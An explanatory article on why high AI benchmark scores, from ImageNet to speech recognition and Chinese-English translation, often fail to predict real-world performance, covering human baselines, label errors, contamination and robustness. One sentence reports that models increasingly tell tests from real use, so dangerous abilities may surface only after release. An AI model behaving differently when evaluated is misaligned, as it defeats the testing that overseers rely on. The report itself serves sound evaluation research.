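# High AI benchmark scores that failed to translate into real-world performance

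## What does a benchmark score claim about the world outside the test?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Benchmark results have influenced the field for decades. In 1987, the first speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the leading AI methods could not beat plain statistical ones. The result helped dry up funding for years, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In 2012, a neural network won easily on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, and the deep learning boom began.

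Companies now present each new language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) with a table of benchmark scores, many at or above the level of human experts. But systems with excellent scores have often performed much worse in practice, or performed well themselves while helping their users little. The benchmark-to-practice gap is the difference between a system's benchmark score and the performance of the system or its users in the setting the benchmark is meant to represent.

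### What goes into the number

GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school maths word problems, has the usual parts of a benchmark. Each problem is one item, and an answer key gives the correct result. A grader, which can be a rule, a program, another model or a person, decides whether an answer counts as correct; GSM8K's grader checks for an exact match with the key. A metric combines these verdicts into one figure, usually the share of items correct. Many benchmarks add a human baseline, the score of particular people under particular conditions. "Above human level" means above those people, who may have been specialists with plenty of time or paid annotators in a hurry.

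Testers also make choices that the benchmark may leave open, such as how to word the prompt and which harness to use (the software that gives a model tools and runs it on the task). GSM8K's creators gave their model a calculator, so a tester who doesn't provide one measures something slightly different under the same name.

The formula in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes plain how much the final figure owes to the choice of items:

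S = (1/n) × [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)]

Here n is the number of items, zᵢ is the difficulty of item i on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(z) is the model's expected performance on items of difficulty z. Suppose a model solves 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones. It would score 82% on a benchmark with four easy items for every hard one, and 43% if the proportions were reversed. The model has no single "real" level until somebody specifies which mix of tasks matters.

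### From a score to a useful system

Someone who buys a system because of its benchmark score relies on five claims. Each can be false even when the earlier ones are true, and each failure has an everyday example.

1. The model got these items right. (A quiz program rejects "NYC" because its key holds "New York City".)
2. It has the ability the items stand for. (A learner driver memorises the published theory questions, passes, and cannot read a real junction.)
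3. It keeps that ability on new inputs. (Dictation software works in a quiet study and garbles the same speaker in a kitchen with the radio on.)
4. Its output meets the standard that practitioners apply. (A translated letter has every fact right but mixes the formal and informal "you", so the office rewrites it before sending.)
5. People who use it do better. (The satnav has the correct route, and the driver, busy with the screen, misses the exit.)

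A benchmark score can be too high or too low even as a measure of how well a model handles the test's own questions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of a logic puzzle that requires its answer in a complicated format. A model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong looks worse at logic than it is.

Most of the argument about benchmarks is over whether answering the test items demonstrates a broader ability. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure construct validity, and they developed the idea for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers because "reasoning", unlike length, has no definite metric. The paper recommends a scheme from social science that starts with a loose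 background concept, defines a precise version of it, builds an instrument for that version, and only then takes measurements. For GSM8K, the loose concept would be reasoning, the precise version would be multi-step problem-solving with basic arithmetic, the instrument would be the word problems and their answer key, and the measurement would be a percentage. Problems arise when someone treats that percentage as a measure of reasoning in general.

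Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare general claims based on benchmarks to a children's story in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The rooms hold a finite and rather arbitrary set of things, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that benchmarks for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" are likewise specific and finite, and cannot support claims of general ability. They object to presenting these benchmarks as general measures, but don't deny that they are useful.

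A model can also answer test questions correctly because the questions or their answers were in its training data. This is called contamination, and it means a high score may not reflect ability, just as a driver can pass a theory test by memorising the paper. A subtler problem comes from how examiners choose questions. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on it would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers.

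The dictation software in the noisy kitchen is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained and tested on and those it later receives. The shift can be small. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites work in which adding irrelevant information to a maths problem significantly lowered models' accuracy.

The same report describes an AI agent whose code worked but did not meet the practitioner's standard, because it still needed a lot of human work on documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use it in a real project. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a general reason to expect this. He points out that benchmark tasks are mostly well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas office work connects to other work, its goals shift along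 the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

### How carefully do benchmark designers check?

A benchmark score is direct evidence only of how well the model did on the test items, and any broader claim needs its own evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review led from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how often benchmark designers supply that evidence. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered the same questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks and metric it used, and what its designers claimed.

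Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested or vague. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

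A benchmark is a sample of questions, so the precision of a score depends on how many it contains. If a model would solve a share p of all the questions that could have been on the test, its score on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). At p = 0.8 and 100 questions, this is 4 points, so a 3-point lead over another model may be luck. At the same p on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, it is about a third of a point. But a larger test only reduces the error due to chance, and its score can still mislead if the questions measure the wrong thing.

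The review has limitations. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies build and release without peer review. Its percentages are based on what authors wrote, and a paper that never justifies its test may still contain a good one. The review's worked example, GSM8K, is judged "generally valid" for grade-school maths, although models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. The reviewers' doubts are about treating success on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning".

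### The gap as a subtraction

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) defines the gap as deployment performance minus benchmark performance. When higher scores are better, a model that answers 90% of exam questions correctly and 65% of real patients' questions has a gap of −25 points, which means the test overstated how well the model would do in practice. The gap is positive when the test understated this. That can happen when a rigid answer format makes the model lose marks that no user would deduct, or when testers put too little into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training.

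The same paper splits the total into contributions from individual assumptions, such as the assumption that patients describe their symptoms as fully as an exam question does. The split is approximate, because each assumption's share depends on the order in which one drops them. The paper proposes using it mainly to rank assumptions and decide which to test first.

Calculating a gap between a benchmark score and real-world performance also requires measuring both on the same scale. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes this point and adds that nobody can normally estimate the gap without measuring the target ability separately, outside the benchmark. For example, you can't subtract the hours a programmer saves per week from a percentage on a coding test. Much of the discussion of a "gap" compares different kinds of quantities, and the phrase "real-world performance" covers at least three.

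A benchmark score can be read as a claim about how well the model alone will perform on real inputs. The Epic sepsis model is a widely used hospital tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked strong in its developer's internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) includes this case among 28 documented deployments.

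A model's accuracy alone does not reliably predict uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that access to an AI system causes, according to Bengio and colleagues. Mondal and Bhardwaj define a closely related quantity, utility, as the user's capability after interacting with the system minus their capability before, and they point out that "before" can mean two things. Comparing a student who has the AI tool with the same student working unaided today measures assistance. Comparing the student's unaided skill at the end of term with their unaided skill at the start measures learning. A tool can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second, and several of their education cases seem to fit this pattern.

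A model may help a doctor diagnose more accurately without improving the patients' health, because the treatment would have been the same anyway. An experiment that measures only diagnosis cannot detect this, however well it is run.

The 28 cases are good evidence that gaps between benchmark scores and real-world performance occur in medicine, education, law and software. They don't show how common these gaps are, because the paper collected them to illustrate failure and because some involve older predictive tools, such as the sepsis model, rather than the generative AI in the paper's title.

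Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for a broader concern that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or its risk. They expect the tests to overstate usefulness because of outdated benchmarks, contamination, narrow tasks, and automated testing under controlled conditions. Tests can also understate risk. Models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might not show up until after release. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate the size of the gap, and their account of what AI can do, drawn from work published before December 2025, was soon out of date. They reported that the best agents succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours. By April 2026, Lee was reporting an estimate of 12 hours for a newer model, with a range from 5 to 66.

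### Rankings and levels

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that benchmarks helped the field despite these problems because the order in which they rank models tends to carry over to other data. He thinks people should have trusted those rankings but not the scores themselves, which don't carry over.

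The best evidence that model rankings carry over to new data, even when scores drop, comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models kept almost exactly the same order. Hardt also cites *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. Researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

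The formula for the score helps explain how both things can be true. If one model beats another at every level of difficulty, it stays ahead on any mix of items, however far both scores drop on a harder test. If each model is better at some levels, the mix determines which one scores higher. For example, the earlier model scores 95% on easy items and 30% on hard ones. A rival that scores 85% and 45% would lose to it on the mostly easy benchmark, 77% to 82%, but beat it on the mostly hard one, 53% to 43%.

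Hardt thinks the old stability has weakened for language models. Nobody outside the developer knows what a model saw in training, so a worse model may score higher because it trained more on material like the test. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. Popular benchmarks now also merge many tasks into one ranking, which has the known problems of combining votes, and adding some weak models to the list can reorder the top. As models overtake the people who grade them, researchers turn to models as judges, which favour their own output.

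In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo argues that a benchmark can be useful for tracking improvement even when its scores are a poor measure of how well a system performs. Developers need only a rough signal of whether a change made things better, but anyone deciding whether to use a system on patients needs the score itself to be meaningful. Koyejo thinks critics and defenders of benchmarks mostly talk past each other because they have different uses in mind. He also warns against relying too heavily on the ImageNet result, which shows that model rankings can hold up on a harder test from the same source but tells us little about models trained toward the test.

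*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a benchmark can settle a decision. It cannot, whatever the score, if two cases with identical benchmark results call for different decisions. For example, two models might have the same medical score, but one gets children's doses wrong. A company that finds such a pair can run a pilot before it commits. Koyejo notes that regulators usually can't, and they face developers who will optimise for whatever threshold the rule sets.

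## Did image classifiers that beat people on ImageNet see as well as people?

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that crowd workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. Starting in 2010, researchers held a yearly contest on a part of it that had about 1.2 million training photographs and 1,000 categories, from "abacus" to "Norfolk terrier". Each test photograph had one correct label, and a program could make five guesses. The official measure, top-5 error, was the share of photographs for which none of the guesses matched the label. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, lists the winners' errors: 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014.

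Kaiming He and colleagues then reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). As far as they knew, theirs was the first program to beat the published human figure of 5.1%. They added that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, since programs still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects. The 2026 textbook still gives about 5% as the error of "a trained human" and credits the first win to ResNet, which reached 3.57% later in 2015.

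### The people behind the 5.1%

The 5.1% human error rate came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the contest, describe the test in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Annotators saw each photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and picked five categories. The person who got 5.1% wrong had practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test, at about one a minute. Another annotator, who had practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Almost half of those errors came from overlooking the correct category in the list.

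Whether a program had reached "human level" depended on which person it was compared with. GoogLeNet, the program that won in 2014, lost to the more practised annotator (6.8% error to 5.1% on the same photographs) and easily beat the other one (5.8% to 12.0%). On the 204 photographs that both annotators labelled, counting a photograph as correct if either of them got it right gives a joint error of 2.4%, about half of GoogLeNet's 4.9%. The sample was also too small to confirm the 2015 program's lead of 0.16 points, because an error of 5.1% on 1,500 photographs has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points.

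The practised annotator and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of errors. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the person's errors to confusing similar species and breeds (ImageNet has more than 120 kinds of dog), and 24% to not knowing that a category was on the list. About 21% of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and 13% involved photographs with colour filters, but the researchers traced none of the person's errors to either cause. A program could therefore make as few errors as the annotator by knowing more dog breeds, while still missing things that almost anyone would notice.

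### One photograph, several right answers

Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that 99.7% of the contest's labels were correct, but a photograph can have more than one correct label. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, give the example of a photograph labelled "picket fence" that has a groom, a bow tie and a gown in the foreground, all ImageNet categories. Top-1 accuracy accepts only a first guess that matches the label, so a program that names the gown is marked wrong. Allowing five guesses helps, but it makes other photographs too easy. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can name all five and be certain of being marked correct.

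Three members of the team reviewed all 182,597 distinct first guesses that 72 classifiers had made on about 40,000 photographs and judged which were acceptable. They found that 18.2% of the ImageNet photographs had more than one valid label. When any valid label counted as correct, the median classifier scored 8.9 percentage points higher than on top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than on top-5.

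Other checks found that ImageNet's labels had marked some of the programs' correct answers as errors. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) showed crowd workers the photographs that a ResNet had been marked wrong on, along with its guesses. The ResNet's top-5 error fell from 6.44% to between 1.37% and 1.94%, depending on which photographs the workers reviewed. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan and colleagues had experts review the remaining errors of later programs. Nearly half turned out not to be mistakes, though 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

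Beyer and colleagues worried that newer programs were learning the habits of ImageNet's labellers. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), they kept the original label wherever a group of models all agreed with it and sent the other 24,889 of the 50,000 photographs to crowd workers, five for each task. On the new labels, recent programs had improved substantially less than on the old ones. An imperfect answer key can therefore understate how good a program is while overstating how fast programs are improving, and many later benchmarks have imperfect keys too.

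### New photographs by the old recipe

When Recht and his co-authors rebuilt the ImageNet test, every program lost 11 to 14 points, although the ranking barely changed. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes how closely they followed the original procedure. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in a similar period. At least ten crowd workers saw each photograph in a grid and selected the ones that showed the target category. The share of workers who select a photograph is its selection frequency. For each category, the team chose ten photographs, 10,000 in total, whose selection frequencies matched those in the original test.

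The best program's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. The margin of error on 10,000 photographs is about one point, so chance could not explain the drop. Recht and colleagues also doubted that researchers had overfitted to the test by tuning their programs on the same photographs for years. Overfitting should have made the newest programs lose the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had inflated every program's score by a similar amount.

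They mainly suspected the selection of photographs. They built two more versions of the test from the same pool, again with correct labels. With only the photographs that workers selected most often, the programs scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. With photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, they scored 3 points lower. Across all the versions, the average score varied by 14 points because of a detail of data cleaning. That is about as much as scores varied between the neural networks they tested, excluding the oldest and weakest.

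Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the matching step. With about ten workers per photograph, a selection frequency is only a rough estimate. The paper compares the problem to searching a pile of fair coins for ones that always land heads. If you flip each coin ten times and keep those that land heads every time, a few will pass by luck, but they will still land tails half the time afterwards. Similarly, some ambiguous Flickr photographs entered the new test because the workers who saw them happened to approve them.

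Their simple model illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a higher Beta(α+1, β) distribution in ImageNet. After matching with n workers per photograph, a share n/(n+α+β) of the new test is distributed like ImageNet and the rest like the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, those shares are 71% and 29%.

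To test the explanation, the team showed photographs from both sets to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one, although the first measurement had put the new set slightly ahead. After the team corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) finds that nearly half of the new photographs have more than one valid label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop in accuracy to such photographs being more common in the new set than in the old one.

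### People on the same photographs

People might have found the new photographs harder too, so Shankar and colleagues tested this. Five of them trained for about two months on other ImageNet photographs, with special drills on dogs, insects and monkeys, and then labelled 1,000 photographs from each set in random order. The team counted an answer as correct if it matched any valid label.

| | Original ImageNet (%) | New test set (%) |
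| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| Best program tested (2020) | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 |

The best program beat two of the five people on the original photographs and none of them on the new ones. Each person's score changed by less than one point between the two sets, while the programs' scores fell by 5 to 8 points, even when any valid label counted as correct. On the original photographs, the five people scored 3 to 9 points higher than the programs of early 2015, when the claims of superhuman accuracy began.

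These people were unusually dedicated: they used a 400-page labelling guide and had asked a dog-show judge about difficult breeds. Three of them had earlier reviewed labels for the test photographs, then stayed away from the data for six months. But persons D and E had never seen the photographs and did just as well. Most of the people's errors were on animals. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person scored over 99% on both sets, while the best network scored 95% and 89%.

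Engstrom's correction does not remove the gap between people and programs. The new test seems harder than the original, so it is a flawed measure of how much researchers had overfitted. But the extra difficulty lowered the programs' scores and had almost no effect on those of trained people.

### Odd angles, bad weather and photographs chosen to be difficult

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* from photographs that crowd workers took with a mobile app, varying the background, the object's rotation and the camera angle. The 113 categories it shares with ImageNet contain 18,574 photographs, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Programs did 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks. Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that many of the scenes are cluttered, so the test mixes recognising an object with finding it. He also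 questioned the quality of some labels, but still found a substantial drop after allowing for that, as Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested programs on damaged copies of ImageNet photographs. Their test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, motion blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. For each kind, they divide a program's total error over the five levels by AlexNet's total. The program's score is the average of the 15 ratios, scaled so that AlexNet, the 2012 winner, scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so its error on corrupted photographs was only 23% lower than AlexNet's, though its error on clean ones was 45% lower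 (23.9% against 43.5%). When they counted only the increase in error that the corruption caused, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50. They also cite an experiment in which people beat networks on noisy and blurred pictures, even after the networks had trained on noise and blur.

ImageNet-A, from Hendrycks and co-authors' *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), contains unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. The team ran a ResNet-50 on a large collection of user-tagged photographs and deleted every one that it got right or got wrong with low confidence. After a manual check, 7,500 photographs in 200 categories remained, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021). A low score on ImageNet-A doesn't measure ordinary performance, because the test includes only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Surprisingly, other networks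 failed on them too. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 did little better than chance, while scores rose very quickly among stronger ones.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Programs may do well on ImageNet because they use cues that work on its photographs but not elsewhere. For example, a program can identify many boats by the water around them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "shortcuts" for decision rules like this, which work on standard benchmarks but fail in more demanding conditions.

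Russakovsky and colleagues concluded from the contest's own results that distinctive backgrounds helped programs name very large objects. They took the best entry for each category and compared objects of different real-world sizes, after adjusting for how much of the picture the objects filled. Programs correctly labeled very large things, such as mosques and boathouses, 96.4% of the time, but could mark where they were in the picture only 73.4% of the time. For somewhat smaller things, such as killer whales, the figures were 97.0% and 82.4%.

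In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues used software to make pictures in which an object's shape and surface texture conflict, such as one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Most people said "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant". The team then trained a network on repainted photographs in which the texture gave no clue to the category. This network relied much more on shape and also coped better with many kinds of image distortion. This suggests that the networks could have learned shapes, but texture was enough to do well on ImageNet.

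### Effective robustness

A program that scores higher on ImageNet usually scores higher on a shifted test as well, so a higher shifted score does not show that it handles the shift any better. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness to separate the two:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of program f on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected from the standard accuracy, using a line fitted to ordinary ImageNet programs. A program on the line has ρ = 0.

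They imagine a program that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The program with 76% looks better on the shifted test. For the rebuilt ImageNet test, Recht and colleagues found that the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. This predicts 68.6% for a program at 80% and 79.7% for a program at 90%. The effective robustness of the weaker program is therefore 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points, and that of the stronger one is 76 − 79.7 = −3.7. (Taori and colleagues fit their line to log-odds, which changes the numbers somewhat.)

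A program with positive effective robustness (ρ) isn't necessarily useful, because a change to its training can raise ρ while lowering its accuracy on both the original and shifted images. Taori's team therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a training method causes. Training on images that an attacker has subtly altered raised effective robustness on one set of video frames by an average of 6.7 points, but it lowered ResNet-50 models' accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points.

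In a study of 204 programs under 213 test conditions, robustness to artificial damage, such as added noise, was a poor predictor of robustness to naturally different photographs. Only larger and more varied training data helped with several natural shifts, and the benefit was small. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points of effective robustness, and some networks with comparably large training sets gained nothing.

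### How much of the gap has closed?

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP matched ResNet-50 on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and it did far better than ResNet-50 on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. When the team fitted CLIP to ImageNet's labels, its ImageNet score rose considerably, but its average score on the shifted tests fell a little. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can improve on the benchmark without getting better at handling unfamiliar photographs.

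According to Vasudevan and colleagues, the best models of 2022 scored above 97% on a subset of ImageNet with multiple labels, about the same as the best person in Shankar's study. But 40% of the models' remaining mistakes were obvious, so a model can match a person's score and still make errors a person would not.

Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet scores usually also did better on other image collections after retraining. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt later tested this in *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (2023), using six collections assembled to solve practical problems, such as identifying animals in camera-trap pictures and classifying land from satellite images. On several of them, networks with higher ImageNet scores were not consistently better. On some, changing how the training pictures were cropped and altered helped even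 when switching to a network with a higher ImageNet score did not.

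## Did speech, translation and reading systems reach human level between 2016 and 2020?

The human score that image classifiers overtook in 2015 came from one annotator. Microsoft used stronger human baselines, paying professionals to do the same work as its systems, when it announced that they had matched people at transcribing telephone calls in 2016 and at translating Chinese news in 2018. Other teams then repeated the comparisons with more careful transcribers, better-qualified judges and whole articles instead of single sentences, and people usually did better than the systems. While reading systems were catching up with the human score on their main test, two researchers found that adding one sentence to the passage could more than halve the systems' scores.

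### Transcribing telephone calls

Microsoft tested its speech system on two sets of recorded English calls. In Switchboard, two strangers discuss an assigned topic. In CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The test recordings come from an evaluation that the US standards agency NIST held in 2000. They include about two hours of Switchboard and an hour and a half of CallHome, with more than 21,000 words from each.

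The usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in a human transcript of the speech. Suppose a caller says "I did not take the blue pills yesterday", which is eight words. A system that writes "did not take the blue pill yesterday yeah" has left out one word, replaced one and added one, so its error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The formula counts all errors equally, so a system that writes "I did take the blue pills yesterday" has an error rate of 12.5% for its one error, although it has reversed the meaning.

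*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported system error rates of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, against 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. Researchers had previously put human error at 4%, but the team could trace that number only to a "personal communication". To get a better one, they added the test recordings, without comment, to one week's batch of the dozens of hours of audio that a commercial vendor regularly transcribed for Microsoft. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected the result. The transcribers heard the same short clips as the machine, from one side of the conversation at a time, so they couldn't use the other speaker's replies to work out an unclear word.

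The machine's lead on Switchboard was about 21 words out of 21,400. If errors were independent, an error rate of 5.9% on that many words would have a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, which is larger than the lead. The result therefore supports a tie at most.

IBM's speech group thought a 5.9% error rate was suspiciously high for people, so it ran its own measurement through the transcription company Appen, reported in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Three transcribers with good records on earlier projects worked independently, and a fourth, more senior one checked their transcripts. The three listened to the audio three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of it. The check took up to two more hours.

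| | Switchboard error rate (%) | CallHome error rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's system (2016) | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's system (2017) | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1 / 5.6 | 8.7 / 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3 / 5.1 | 6.9 / 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7 / 5.2 | 8.0 / 7.6 |

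On Switchboard, Microsoft's system would have beaten only one of IBM's three transcribers, and only before the transcripts were checked. On CallHome, all three transcribers beat both Microsoft's and IBM's systems even before the check. Saon and colleagues concluded that human parity was attainable on Switchboard but had not yet been achieved, and that on CallHome it was "a distant dream".

Most of the gap between Microsoft's 11.3% and IBM's 6.8% estimates of human error on CallHome comes from words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. They omitted "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted them 20 and 18 times. Xiong and colleagues had suggested that professionals under pressure to be productive might skip words they were unsure of. If so, the 11.3% partly reflects working conditions. IBM's figure is also skewed, because it belongs to the best of three people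 whom Appen had chosen for their good work. Microsoft compared its system with roughly a vendor's ordinary service, which is the right comparison for a company that wants to replace its transcription vendor. But the claim that a machine hears as well as people do needs a comparison with people who are trying hard.

The Switchboard test also gave the machines an advantage. Of its 40 speakers, 36 appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations, and Saon and colleagues say their models were very good at memorising speech patterns. Nearly all the training recordings were Switchboard-like conversations. These similarities may explain why the error rate of IBM's system almost doubled from Switchboard to CallHome, while the best human transcriber's rose by only a third.

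Microsoft's system mostly made the same errors as people, on short words such as "it" and "and", but unlike people, it often confused "uh-huh" with "uh". Listeners use "uh-huh" to encourage the other person to keep talking, and speakers use "uh" to show that they haven't finished, so swapping them misrepresents who wants to speak. The confusion added only about 0.2 points to the word error rate. Xiong and colleagues suspected that the people who transcribed the training data had treated the two inconsistently.

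IBM's 10.3% doesn't show how well speech recognisers perform in 2026, but human error is still hard to measure. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that conversational speech has no objectively correct transcript, only those that people make. Transcribers also lack the background knowledge that the speakers share. A word error rate on a conversation therefore measures disagreement with another transcriber, which may not always be a mistake. The same paper puts human error as low as 5.8%, a figure other studies have used as a benchmark, although IBM's best transcriber had reached 5.1%. It adds that people may find accented and non-native speech harder to transcribe, so a human baseline from one group of speakers may not hold for another.

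### Translating the news

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of a system's translations and their ratings of human translations of the same text. A system can meet this definition because its translations are as good as the human ones, or because the ratings are too few or too careless to reveal a difference.

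Microsoft tested its systems on 2,001 news sentences from the 2017 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the field's main yearly competition. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The team mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch careless workers. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional human translation 68.5. Hassan and colleagues limited their claim to this test and said it might not extend to other languages or kinds of text. They also released their data, which made the later criticism possible.

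Half of the "Chinese" test sentences were originally written in English. The contest's organisers use the same test set in both directions, so they had 1,000 English sentences translated into Chinese, which Microsoft's system then translated back. Translators tend to simplify, which makes a translated text easier to translate again. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, measured this simplification with the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. The ratio was 13% higher in the sentences originally written in Chinese, meaning their vocabulary was more varied.

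Toral and colleagues asked five people to rank Microsoft's translation, the human translation and Google Translate's output for 503 sentences. The judges went through each article in order and could see the neighbouring Chinese sentences. They ranked the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's on text originally written in Chinese. On text that had been translated into Chinese from English, they ranked Microsoft's slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

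The team then reanalysed the ratings from Microsoft's own crowd workers. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation led by about 5 points out of 100. This lead was borderline significant in one analysis (p = 0.06) and statistically significant in another that used only those sentences (p < 0.05). These results count against the parity claim without relying on new judges or ratings.

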